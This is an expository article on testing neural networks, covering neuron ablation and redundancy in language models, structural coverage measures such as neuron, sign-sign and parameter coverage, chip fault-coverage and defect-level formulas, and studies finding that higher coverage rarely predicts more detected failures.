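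The method still requires someone to choose S, and for neurons each choice would require another 459 million passes on 1,000 inputs. A gradient version may avoid this, since it did almost as well in the same experiment, at 93.8%. After removing a neuron, an auditor could then use one backward pass to estimate the new effect of every other neuron. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one, screening all 105 billion pairs in Llama-3.1-8B would take about nine weeks on the processor in the earlier example. This estimate is optimistic, because Gong and colleagues tested attention heads in a small model. The screen would also miss groups in which two or more neurons have to fail before another becomes important.

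Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of this apparent repair comes from weakening opposition rather than from a dormant part switching on. They studied how four language models judge whether a statement is true, and found one or two "core" neurons in each that carry more than half of the verdict. Many later parts, which they call counterweights, push against the core even in the intact model. Removing the core removes the signal that the counterweights oppose, so their opposition fades.

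For example, suppose a core neuron adds 4 points to the right answer and a counterweight subtracts half of whatever the core adds. The intact total is 4 − 2 = 2. Removing the core brings both contributions to 0, so the total falls by only 2 points. Ablation therefore understates the core's 4-point contribution by half, even though no part of the model detects or repairs the damage.

They describe a later part's contribution as a straight line:

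E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the dose of core signal from the table above, "own" is the contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is negative for a counterweight. A part that stayed dormant until the core failed would instead give a flat line with a sudden rise. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two others fairly well. All these parts were ones whose weights promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

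A counterweight can be visible in the intact model. Ablating it makes the right answer more likely, so a tester who records improvements as well as damage has a chance of finding it. In Gemma-2-9B-it, one counterweight lowered the verdict score by 2.1 points, compared with a total of 9.5 for the whole model. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the featured counterweight lowered it by only 0.10, which a tester could easily overlook. The match between a later part's input weights and the core's output direction is a moderate to strong predictor of the size of γ, so an auditor could also use the stored weights to choose which pairs to test.

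Both explanations may be right. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) takes the small model Pythia-410M and removes ten heads that retrieve earlier text, one after another. As more heads are removed, the backup response grows, and the heads that normally suppress copying suppress it less. By the tenth removal, almost no suppression is left, so reducing it further can do little to offset more damage.

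### Six neurons for the word after "an"

Parts that are active at the same time can also be redundant. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons, in six different layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that make the model predict a word beginning with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 texts ending in "an", ablating all six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons changed most predictions very little. Ablating the original six changed the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial".

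To see how the six share the work, the researchers first switched off all the other neurons in those layers except four that are almost always active. They then tried all 64 combinations of the six on 100 texts:

| Neurons removed from the group | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| The strongest and one other | 0.65 |
| The strongest and two others | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

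The strongest neuron can perform most of the group's function alone, with a divergence of 0.68, but removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, because the neurons contribute unequally but can partly replace one another. A tester who ablated one neuron at a time and used their cut-off of 0.2 would mark all six as harmless.

### Facts that depend on many neurons

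Factual recall often has the same problem on a larger scale. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so researchers can interpret them, but ablating them one at a time would show few to be necessary.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied whole layers. Given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a model should answer "German". They searched for a minimal set of layers that must process the name for the model to answer correctly. They fed the skipped layers data from the same sentence about Bill Gates, so that those layers couldn't supply the answer. They then searched again, allowing the processing to finish later in the model. For 80.1% of facts in Llama 3.1 8B and 82.7%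 in Qwen3 8B, the second search found a different set that also worked.

The alternative sets were longer than the original ones, averaging 9.5 steps instead of 5.9 in Llama. They may also share layers with the original sets, so one fault could still disable both. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not use these alternatives in normal operation. The experiment also routes the data between layers by hand, so it doesn't show that a damaged model would switch to the alternative by itself.

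Abstract ideas may involve even more neurons. *How Language Models Make Analogies* (2026) describes silencing the neurons for one general pattern, such as a tipping point, in a model with 1.1 million neurons. The model could no longer name the pattern in a text but could still name the text's topic. The set for each pattern contained 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the total, and silencing the same number of random neurons did not have this effect. This suggests that an auditor who removed one neuron at a time would not have found the pattern, although the experiment doesn't show that every neuron in the set is necessary.

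*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for much smaller groups, based on 200 people and things that appear in a set of factual questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing a few neurons in the early layers stopped the model from recalling facts about one of these people or things in particular. The evidence was weaker in six other models. The suppressed neurons may identify who or what the question is about before the model retrieves any facts. A fault in them would resemble one on a chip line before it branches, because every later route would receive the same error.

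### Single neurons and weights that ruin the output

Some parts have no effective backup. Shilov and colleagues describe a group of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in a text, such as the filename "Delta.exe". Removing one particular neuron of the seven raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, which is more damage than removing all six neurons in the "an" group caused. The core neuron that Ahmad and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B-Instruct accounts for 52.7% of the model's true-or-false verdict. When they replaced its activation with one from the opposite kind of statement, the verdict score fell from 7.78 to 3.67.

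A single weight can matter even more. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that setting one weight to zero can destroy a language model's ability to write text. The model's perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss) rose about a thousandfold, so the loss increased by about 7. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell to the level of guessing.

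Once someone simulates such a fault, almost any text reveals it, but the weight is hard to find among billions. If an auditor randomly sampled 9,604 weights from a model with 8 billion, only about one such sample in 830,000 would include a given weight. Yu and colleagues find these weights with one forward pass by looking for the extreme activations they produce. An auditor should therefore use a random sample to get a fair estimate of the rate and a targeted search for outliers to find the extreme cases.

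### Why the chip assumption is unsafe here

On a chip, tests for single faults also catch nearly all multiple faults, because they cover nearly all single faults. A second fault can hide the first only if it blocks or cancels the error, and other test patterns usually bring the error to an output by another route. Designers also avoid most unnecessary redundancy because it takes up space.

A neural network doesn't meet these conditions. Training doesn't remove redundancy the way a chip designer would, and many single faults have no visible effect. An auditor who discards those faults as harmless also has no reason to test them in combination. In the "an" group, a text ending in "an" reveals none of the six single faults at the 0.2 cut-off. A program that keeps only inputs that detect a listed fault wouldn't keep that text for this group, even though the text would reveal the loss of three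 of the neurons together.

Damage can also affect several parts at once. Further training changes many weights together, and a faulty arithmetic unit can affect every neuron it helps compute. Tests generated for random damage to 5% or 10% of the weights may not reveal the loss of a few related neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has about 10³¹ possible groups of six neurons, so choosing groups at random would almost certainly miss the six that handle "an".

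Auditors can choose groups more sensibly by looking for neurons that are influential together. Shilov and colleagues ran the gradient score on 10 million texts, linked neurons that often ranked among the five most influential in their layers on the same text, and used a clustering program to find groups of up to 128 neurons. They then tested each group on other texts, first by removing it and then by keeping it while removing the other neurons in the same layers. The groups could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of texts, compared with 3% for a random baseline.

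That leaves about 90% of texts without such a group. The method also depends on gradients in the intact model, so it can find neurons that act together but may miss a backup that stays inactive until another part fails. An auditor could look for such backups by removing each discovered group and recomputing the gradient scores, as Gong and colleagues did with attention heads. The auditor could also check whether removing a whole group disrupts the behaviour. If the behaviour stays largely intact, the group is missing some of the parts that support it. The verb-agreement neurons that Arora and colleagues found pass this check, which suggests that the group already contained most of its backups.

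## How neural network coverage is measured

Fault simulation runs the network once for every combination of fault and input. Software engineers have proposed scores, also called coverage, that need much less computation. To calculate one, they run each test input once, record what the neurons do, and summarize the record as a number, usually a percentage. Most of these scores measure whether a part of the network was active during the tests, not whether an error in it would have reached the output.

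Neural network coverage is adapted from software testing, where statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that misbehaves only when its input is 0xdeadbeef. A random 32-bit input would have that value about once in 4.3 billion tries, but a coverage report would show that no test had run the faulty statement.

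A neural network has no such branches, since nearly every input goes through the same arithmetic. Pei and colleagues therefore treat a neuron as covered if its activation exceeds a threshold t:

neuron coverage = neurons with an activation above t on at least one test ÷ all neurons

The formula printed in the paper requires a neuron to activate on every test to count as covered, but the written definition and the algorithm require activation on at least one. In the paper's example, a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons, so the coverage is 62.5%.

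Pei and colleagues motivate neuron coverage with the example of a network that sorts images into cars and faces. The network might mistake a red-nosed clown for a car, and ordinary tests would rarely activate the "nose" and "red" neurons together. But neuron coverage counts each neuron separately. An ordinary face covers the "nose" neuron and a red car covers the "red" one, so tests can cover both without ever activating them together.

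### Active neurons with hidden faults

A network with three neurons shows the difference from fault coverage:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3)

score = h₁ + h₂ + 0.2 · h₃

The label is positive if the score is above 0.5. The fault list has three entries, one for each neuron stuck at 0.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Score | Fault that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
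| (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | h₁ stuck at 0 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2.2 | h₂ stuck at 0 |
| (4, 4) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.0 | h₃ stuck at 0 |

The first two inputs activate all three neurons, so neuron coverage with t = 0 is 100%, but fault coverage is only 67%. On (1, 3), h₃ is active but adds just 0.2 to the score, and the label stays positive without it. The input therefore excites the fault but doesn't propagate it to the label.

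Adding the input (4, 4) brings fault coverage to 100%. Neuron coverage is already as high as it can go, so a tester who kept only the inputs that raise it would discard (4, 4). A tester who can read the score doesn't need (4, 4) to detect the loss of h₃, because that loss lowers the score on (1, 3) from 2.2 to 2.0. Unlike neuron coverage, fault coverage therefore depends on what the tester can see.

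### Ranges, boundaries and top neurons

Neuron coverage treats an activation just above the threshold like one a hundred times larger. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed finer measures. They run the training data first and note each neuron's lowest and highest activation, which they call low and high. For k-multisection coverage, they divide this range into k equal sections:

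k-multisection coverage = sections reached by at least one test, summed over all neurons ÷ (k × number of neurons)

Suppose h₃ ranged from 0 to 10 in training and k = 5. The inputs (2, 1) and (1, 3) give h₃ = 0 and h₃ = 1, both in the lowest section. The input (4, 4) gives h₃ = 5, which is in a new section, so it raises coverage. The input (1, 9) would also raise coverage, because it gives h₃ = 7, but the fault would go undetected. This input also gives h₂ = 8, so the network's score is 9.4 and would still be 8 without h₃.

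A single input usually puts each neuron's output in exactly one of its k sections. According to *DeepGini* (2019), almost all single inputs therefore have the same k-multisection coverage, so the measure can't be used to rank them. A test set needs at least k inputs to reach 100% coverage.

Two other measures count activations outside the training range:

boundary coverage = (neurons that exceed high + neurons that fall below low) ÷ (2 × number of neurons)

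strong-activation coverage = neurons that exceed high ÷ number of neurons

If a ReLU neuron was off for at least one training input, its lowest output in training is 0, and no input can push it lower. If this is true of every neuron, boundary coverage can't exceed 50%, because the lower boundaries can't be crossed but still count toward the total. Untestable faults limit fault coverage on a chip in the same way.

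In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran the 10,000 standard test images through LeNet-5, a small digit classifier. Strong-activation coverage, the share of neurons that at least one image pushed above their training maximum, was 1.16%. Boundary coverage, which counts both the maximum and the minimum for each neuron, was exactly half that, 0.58%, so no image took a neuron below its training minimum. The scores are low because the test images closely resemble the training images, so a low score on these two measures may mean only that the tests are ordinary.

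Top-k coverage needs no training data:

top-k coverage = neurons among the k most active in their layer on at least one test ÷ all neurons

Top-k coverage counts a neuron as covered if it is among the k most active in its layer for at least one test input. A covered neuron may still have no effect on the network's answer, and in a layer of k neurons or fewer, every neuron qualifies. Raising k can never lower the score, because the ten most active neurons are also among the thousand most active. But Usman and colleagues report that top-k coverage for LeNet-1 falls from 88.57% at k = 10 to 1.0% at k = 1,000, so their tool can't be using this definition. Comparing published scores therefore requires checking how the software calculates them.

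### Pairs, combinations and paths

The sign-sign measure covers the effect of one neuron on another. It adapts modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which NASA developed and aviation guidance applies to the most critical flight software. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision by itself. In the circuit y = (a AND b) OR c, the patterns 110 and 010 differ only in a, and y changes from 1 to 0, so together they cover a.

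Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, apply this to neuron i in one layer and neuron j in the next. The pair counts as covered if the tests include two inputs between which

- neuron i switches on or off,
- no other neuron in i's layer switches, and
- neuron j switches on or off.

Sign-sign coverage is the share of neuron pairs in adjacent layers that the tests cover. The tests cover a pair if, between two of the inputs, both neurons change sign and no other neuron in the earlier layer does. Each neuron in a covered pair is therefore on for one of the two inputs, so full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage.

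This comes closer to fault detection, because the tester checks that a change reaches the next layer, though the change may not reach the output. The definition also doesn't isolate the effect of neuron i, since the other neurons in its layer may change in value as long as they don't switch.

In one of the paper's examples, a pair counts as covered even though the first neuron didn't cause the second to switch. The sum entering neuron j is 2a − 7b, where a and b are two activations in the previous layer. From the first input to the second, a falls from 0.4 to 0 and b rises from 0 to 2. The definition treats a sum of exactly 0 as "on", so b, whose sum starts at 0, stays on and only a counts as switching. The sum entering j falls from 0.8 to −14, so j switches off and the pair (a, j) counts as covered. But the change in b caused j to switch, since it alone would have brought the sum to −13.2,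 while the change in a alone would have brought it to 0, which still counts as on.

Ordinary inputs rarely meet the second condition, because two different images usually switch many neurons at once. Usman and colleagues applied the measure to groups of neurons in a digit classifier and got 0% coverage from 800 images that included all ten digits. Sun and colleagues constructed suitable pairs of inputs with linear programs and covered 86.7% to 100% of the neuron pairs in ten small networks. Three variants of the measure replace one or both switches with a large change in value. The tester has to decide what counts as large. Sun and colleagues used a twofold and a fivefold increase, and they describe these choices as experimental.

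Other measures count combinations within a layer. DeepCT, surveyed in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), counts the on/off combinations that the tests produce in groups of t neurons. With t = 2, the three-neuron network has three pairs with four combinations each, or 12 in all. The inputs (2, 1) and (1, 3) produce six of them, and (4, 4) adds two more. A test with the clown would also raise the count. But h₁ and h₂ can never both be on, so no test set can produce more than 11 of the 12, and in a large network nobody knows how many combinations are impossible.

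*NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) connects coverage to the output by tracing each decision back to the neurons that contributed most to it. It divides the predicted class's score among the neurons of the previous layer according to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer back to the input. The neurons with the largest shares form a critical path, and the coverage score rises when tests produce paths or activations unlike those in the training data. Masking the neurons on the critical paths changed 98.9% of predictions on average, so these neurons clearly affect the output. But the paths include only the largest contributors in each layer, so the score doesn't show whether the tests exercised the other neurons.

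### Covariance and causality

Layer covariance coverage, known as NLC, replaces counting with a statistic. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, give it as

NLC = sum over all layers of Σ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

where the inner sum runs over every pair of neurons in a layer, including each neuron paired with itself. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their deviations from their own averages. NLC is high when the tests spread the activations widely. The raw sum has no maximum, so it isn't a share of anything.

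In the three-neuron network, the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 3) give an NLC of 4.0, and adding (4, 4) raises it to 8.9. Adding a second copy of (2, 1) instead lowers NLC from 4.0 to 3.6, whereas adding a test pattern never lowers fault coverage.

Adding test inputs can lower NLC in practice. Ren and colleagues found that NLC for Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, fell from 0.180 to between 0.162 and 0.177 after they added altered versions of the test texts. A variant called NLC+ ignores inputs that would lower the score, but its result depends on the order of the inputs.

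Causality-aware coverage starts from the connections between neurons:

causality-aware coverage = connections that the tests reveal statistically ÷ all connections

To check a connection from neuron x to neuron y, the method weakens the other neurons that feed y, especially those that vary together with x. It then recalculates y and tests whether x and the new y are still statistically related. On 5,000 correctly classified texts, the score was between 1.7% and 2.7% for Llama-2 and two older transformers, BERT and T5. Like sign-sign coverage, this measure tests more than activation, but it follows a neuron's effect only to the next layer.

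### Neurons in a transformer

Researchers developed most of these measures for image classifiers, so Ren and colleagues had to decide what counts as a neuron in a transformer. In each attention block, they count every number in the heads' combined output and in the result that the block adds to the residual stream. In each MLP layer, they count the hidden activations and the final output. They leave out the intermediate values that determine which tokens each attention head reads from.

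For Llama-3.1-8B, this definition would give about 852,000 units, compared with 458,752 MLP neurons. The usual definition of a neuron excludes nearly half of the 852,000, so a neuron coverage figure for a transformer means little unless the auditor says which units it counts.

Each neuron in a transformer has a separate activation for every token. Ren and colleagues average these to get one value per text, partly to reduce noise, but this makes the result depend on the text's length. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on one rare word and 0 everywhere else. In a text of 100 tokens, its average is 0.05, which is below all the thresholds they used. In a text of ten tokens, its average is 0.5, so the neuron can count as covered. Taking the highest activation instead would avoid this. An auditor would also need a second threshold for negative activations, which never pass a positive one.

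### Thresholds and saturation

For the same model and tests, neuron coverage can range from nearly complete to very low depending on the threshold. The figures below for image models are from Usman and colleagues, and those for language models are from Ren and colleagues.

| Model | Tests | Lowest threshold used | t = 0.50 | t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 10,000 images | 100% (t = 0) | 31.0% | 23.8% |
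| ResNet20 | 10,000 images | 100% (t = 0) | 99.2% | 14.0% |
| BERT | 5,000 texts | 100% (t = 0.25) | 99.9% | 83.0% |
| T5 | 5,000 texts | 99.1% (t = 0.25) | 97.0% | 70.1% |
| Llama-2 | 5,000 texts | 96.6% (t = 0.25) | 60.3% | 37.1% |

The definition gives no reason to choose one threshold over another. A fault model needs no threshold to describe a line stuck at 0, but auditors make a similar choice when they decide how large a change in the output counts as detection.

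At low thresholds, the score reaches its maximum after very few inputs. For LeNet-5, neuron coverage and top-k coverage stopped rising after a tenth of the test images. Usman and colleagues also tested another classifier with 800 images of a single digit, and neuron coverage reached 100% at t = 0 even though the other nine digits were missing.

Finer measures saturate later. With k = 1,000, all 10,000 test images reached only 59.1% of the sections in LeNet-5. Xie and colleagues point out that fine measures need a huge number of inputs, many of which trigger nearly the same decision, while coarse measures miss differences in how a network decides.

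### What the measures cost

The main advantage of these measures over fault simulation is speed. With 1,000 inputs, a tester needs 1,000 forward passes to collect the activations, compared with about 459 million to ablate every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B on each input. The measures differ greatly in what else they require. For the same MLP neurons, the tester would have to keep track of:

| Measure | Items to track |
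|---|---|
| Neuron or top-k coverage | 458,752 neurons |
| Boundary coverage | 917,504 limits |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 1,000 | 459 million sections |
| Sign-sign coverage | 6.4 billion pairs |
| NLC | 6.6 billion covariances |
| On/off combinations of two neurons in a layer | 13 billion |
| On/off combinations of three neurons in a layer | 126 trillion |

The sign-sign figure treats successive MLP layers as neighbours, although a transformer connects them through the residual stream. NLC needs about 26 gigabytes at four bytes per number, or half that if the tester stores each pair once, which is practical, but tracking combinations of three neurons is not. The number of paths grows even faster, with about 3 trillion across three successive layers of 14,336 neurons.

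Sign-sign coverage also takes time, because the tester has to compare inputs in pairs, and 10,000 inputs make about 50 million pairs. Sun and colleagues reduce the work by keeping only the ten strongest incoming connections of each neuron, which gave similar coverage in their small networks. Ren and colleagues similarly reduce the work for causality-aware coverage by calculating it for only three layers.

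Multisection, boundary and strong-activation coverage require running the network over its training data to find each neuron's range. That means tens of thousands of images for an image classifier, but it could mean trillions of tokens for a large language model, and the auditor may not have that data. A sample would probably miss the most extreme activations, so the ranges would be too narrow and test inputs would seem to exceed them too often.

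Ren and colleagues timed three of the least compute-intensive measures while generating 10,000 new texts. On classification tasks, neuron coverage took about 97 seconds, boundary coverage 115 and strong-activation coverage 157. On tasks where the model writes text, such as translation, the same measures took between 36 and 64 minutes.

### Parameter coverage

Parameter coverage is the share of a network's weights that affect its output on at least one input in a test set. *On Functional Test Generation for Deep Neural Network IPs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses it to choose tests that a seller can give to customers who can't see the network's weights, as in *VerIDeep*.

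Neuron coverage is a poor guide for choosing test inputs. Suppose one test activates a neuron and another activates a neuron in the next layer, but no test activates both. Both neurons count as covered, but the weight between them never affects the result because one of them is always off.

Luo and colleagues therefore count weights instead of neurons. A test x covers a weight θ if a small change in θ would alter the network's output F:

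∂F(x)/∂θ ≠ 0

parameter coverage = weights that at least one test covers ÷ all weights

The derivative is nonzero only if the effect of the change reaches the output, so this measure includes both excitation and propagation. The tester needs one forward pass and at least one backward pass for each input, but doesn't have to simulate each fault separately.

To choose the tests, they apply the greedy method to the training images, each time adding the one that covers the most new weights. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, 20 images covered 82% of the weights, but going from 20 to 10,000 images added only about four percentage points. Even the whole training set left about 8% uncovered. They switch to synthetic images once these add more coverage per test. To make these, they start with one blank image per class and use gradients to change each image so that the still-uncovered part of the network assigns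 it to the right class. Together, the two methods covered 92% of the weights with 30 tests.

To compare the tests with ones chosen for neuron coverage, Luo and colleagues made 10,000 altered copies of each classifier for each kind of damage. The results for copies with one large change to a single parameter were:

| Tests | MNIST, neuron coverage | MNIST, parameter coverage | CIFAR-10, neuron coverage | CIFAR-10, parameter coverage |
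|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.0% | 87.2% | 42.2% | 81.0% |
| 20 | 67.4% | 91.1% | 58.3% | 87.2% |
| 30 | 76.3% | 93.5% | 69.2% | 92.2% |
| 50 | 89.1% | 97.3% | 82.8% | 95.7% |

The often-quoted comparison of 87.2% with 59.0% is for ten tests on the MNIST digit classifier. On CIFAR-10, parameter coverage also reached a detection rate of 87.2%, but with 20 tests, and the rival method reached 58.3%. Parameter coverage had a similar advantage for random noise and for small changes to many weights. The advantage shrinks as the number of tests grows, from 28 points to 8 on MNIST. Luo and colleagues cite a paper on combinatorial testing for the rival method, so it isn't entirely clear which activation measure they used.

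Parameter coverage was close to the actual detection rate. On CIFAR-10, 30 tests covered 92% of the weights and detected 92.2% of the single changes. None of the activation measures can be interpreted as directly.

Derivative-based coverage can still be wrong in both directions, as the three-neuron network shows. On (1, 3), the derivative of the score with respect to the weight of 0.2 is h₃ = 1, so the weight counts as covered. Yet setting it to 0 doesn't change the label, so a customer who sees only labels would miss the damage. On (1, 1), h₃ is off and the derivative with respect to h₃'s constant of −3 is zero, so the constant isn't covered. But if an attacker changed the constant to 1, h₃ would become 3, the score would rise from 0 to 0.6, and the label would change. The derivative misses this because it describes only the effect of small changes, and damage can be large.

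The condition that the derivative isn't zero would be the main difficulty in a language model. Smooth activation functions rarely give a derivative of exactly zero, so a single text could cover almost every weight in the MLP layers, however little each one matters. Luo and colleagues had a similar problem with the MNIST classifier, whose neurons use tanh, which is also smooth. They counted a weight only if its derivative exceeded a small cut-off, and an auditor of a language model would have to choose a cut-off too.

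## Whether higher coverage finds more failures

Chip makers trust fault coverage because they can compare it with the number of bad chips that reach customers. Software engineers hoped that tests with higher coverage would similarly reveal more wrong answers from neural networks. Researchers have studied this since 2019, and most have found a weak link or none.

### Fault coverage and defective chips

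In 1981 Williams and Brown published a formula for the defect level, which is the share of bad chips among those that pass the test:

defect level = 1 − Y^(1 − T)

Here Y is the yield and T is the fault coverage. Nakamura, Savir and Fujiwara (2005), in *Defect Level vs. Yield and Fault Coverage*, derive the formula by assuming that a chip has n possible faults, each of which occurs independently with the same probability p. A chip is good if none of them occurs, so Y = (1 − p)ⁿ. The tests detect m of the n faults, so T = m/n. A chip that passes has none of those m faults but may have some of the other n − m. The probability that it has at least one is

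1 − (1 − p)^(n − m) = 1 − Y^(1 − T)

The formula predicts these numbers of defective chips per million shipped:

| Fault coverage | Yield 90% | Yield 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| 90% | 10,481 | 66,967 |
| 95% | 5,254 | 34,064 |
| 99% | 1,053 | 6,908 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

At a yield of 90%, raising coverage from 90% to 99% cuts the number of defective chips that pass testing by a factor of ten. New manufacturing processes typically have yields of 40% to 60%, so the same tests let through many more defective chips.

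The formula also assumes that the test equipment works, which isn't certain when a chip tests itself with built-in circuitry. In an example by Nakamura and colleagues, this circuitry takes up 5% of the chip and detects only 40% of faults when it is faulty. At 90% yield and 95% coverage, allowing for faulty test circuitry raises the calculated defect level from 5,254 to 5,569 per million.

The assumption that faults are independent causes larger errors. One speck of dust can damage several lines, so bad chips often have several faults, and a chip with five faults passes only if the tests miss all five. A model that Agrawal and others published in 1982 allows for this. *On Defect Level Estimation and the Clustering Effect* (de Sousa, 2000) reports that this model fits factory data well, while the Williams–Brown formula fits poorly when engineers use stuck-at coverage for T. If bad chips have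 five faults on average, a deliberately high value, Agrawal's model predicts about 300 defective chips per million that pass at 90% yield and 90% coverage, compared with 10,481 in the table.

De Sousa's own model also allows for clustered faults, and its headline result is that makers could leave ten times as many faults untested. But that comparison assumes the same average number of faults per chip in both models, which gives them different yields. If both have a yield of 80%, the allowance grows by a factor of only about 2.6. To ship no more than 100 defective chips per million, a maker would need 99.955% coverage under Williams–Brown and about 99.88% with de Sousa's example of strong clustering. (The paper gives the first figure as 99.55%, which would let through about 1,000.)

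Engineers therefore rely on experiments as well as the formula. MCADCafe's *14.4 Fault Simulation*, a textbook chapter on custom chips, describes experiments that measured both stuck-at coverage and the quality of the shipped chips. It calls these results "the only justification (but a good one)" for the fault model's assumptions.

### Defects that pass a complete stuck-at test

The formula predicts no defective chips at 100% coverage, but that is true only if the fault list includes every defect. Such lists often omit bridging faults, in which two wires touch.

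Suppose a chip has two separate AND gates, y = a AND b and z = c AND d. The patterns abcd = 1111, 0101 and 1010 detect all 12 stuck-at faults, but they miss a short circuit between wires a and c because a equals c in all three. The pattern 1101 detects it. The correct outputs for that pattern are y = 1 and z = 0, but the short circuit forces a and c to the same value, which makes y wrong if that value is 0 and z wrong if it is 1.

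Real chips often contain bridging faults. In *Detecting Bridging Faults With Stuck-at Test Sets* (1987), Millman and McCluskey concluded from simulations that stuck-at tests are not enough to detect these faults.

One remedy is to detect each stuck-at fault several times with different patterns. In the example, a second pattern that detects a stuck-at-0 fault on a must again have a = b = 1, so it must differ from 1111 in c or d. If that pattern is 1101, it also reveals the short circuit between a and c. McCluskey and Tseng (2000), in *Stuck-fault tests vs. actual defects*, compared many kinds of tests on an experimental chip and found this approach particularly effective, both for chips that fail outright and for those with timing failures. Fault coverage doesn't measure the improvement, because it is 100% with or without the extra patterns.

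Defective chips still reach data centres, where some cause silent data corruption, in which a program produces a wrong result with no sign of an error. According to Computer Architecture Today, a blog for researchers, about 1,000 devices per million are faulty, while makers of commercial chips aim for 100. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) also reports that at least ten times as many defective chips escape factory tests as industry targets allow. About 80% of silent corruptions are thought to come from defects already present when the chip left the factory, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks*.

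AI chips are especially hard to test because they pack so many fast signals close together. Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerator Testing Depends On DFT Innovations* (2026) lists bridging faults, small delays and interference between neighbouring wires among the problems that stuck-at models miss. Makers therefore also test whole systems under realistic conditions. IBM, for example, runs demanding language model workloads on its AI chips and checks the numerical results. Such tests can catch defects missing from the fault list, but they take so long that makers can run only a small selection on each chip.

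### Studies of image classifiers

Early support for neural network coverage came from experiments in which adding adversarial images to a test set raised coverage. The larger set contained more failures, but it also contained more images, which alone could have raised coverage.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, tested whether the size of the test set alone could explain the rise in coverage. On an image classifier, 5,000 photographs reached 58.53% k-multisection coverage, the share of each neuron's activation range that the tests reach. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.50%.

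They then built 500 test sets of equal size for each of nine combinations of model and dataset, varied the proportion of adversarial inputs, and checked whether sets with more adversarial inputs had higher coverage. They repeated this with several attacks, for a total of 29 cases. The proportion of adversarial inputs had at least a moderate positive correlation with k-multisection coverage in one case and a negative correlation in 13. Strong-activation coverage, which counts neurons pushed above their training maximum, did best among the five measures based on individual neurons, but had at least a moderate positive correlation in only five cases.

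Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) had already offered an explanation in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. They found adversarial examples throughout the regions that coverage measures divide a network's behaviour into, so reaching a new region is no more likely to reveal a failure than searching an old one. They concluded that earlier test generators had probably found failures by searching for adversarial examples rather than by raising coverage.

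Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether coverage predicts how well a model resists attack. They trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on the images from each attack, which gave 100 models. They compared 25 measures of coverage, robustness, attack and defence. One robustness measure, the CLEVER score, estimates how much an attacker must change an image to change the model's label. The correlation between this score and neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates, was between −0.16 and −0.29. Among pairs of models that differed on both measures, the model with higher coverage was less robust in about 58% to 65% of pairs.

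That result is weaker evidence against coverage than it may seem, because Dong and colleagues compared models on the same standard test images, whereas a tester usually wants to compare test sets for one model. Their retraining experiment is more relevant. Adding adversarial images raised coverage by different amounts in different models, but the models with larger rises did not become more robust when retrained on those images.

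Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, raised coverage on purpose. They added a term to two standard attacks that rewards an image for spreading activity more evenly across a layer's neurons, and generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. With eight models, two attacks and four activation thresholds, they could calculate up to 64 correlations for each property of the tests:

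| Property of the tests | Strong correlation in the hoped-for direction | Correlation in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| More successful attacks | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| More natural images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| More even spread of predicted classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Both strong correlations with attack success came from the same model and attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0, their correlation was −0.67, so a tester who chose 0 could have reached the opposite conclusion.

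One weakness of the experiment is that the added term competes with the attack. As the researchers gave it more weight, the average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. Some of that fall may come from using one search for two goals, and high-coverage test sets produced another way might do better. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, but they don't call it useless.

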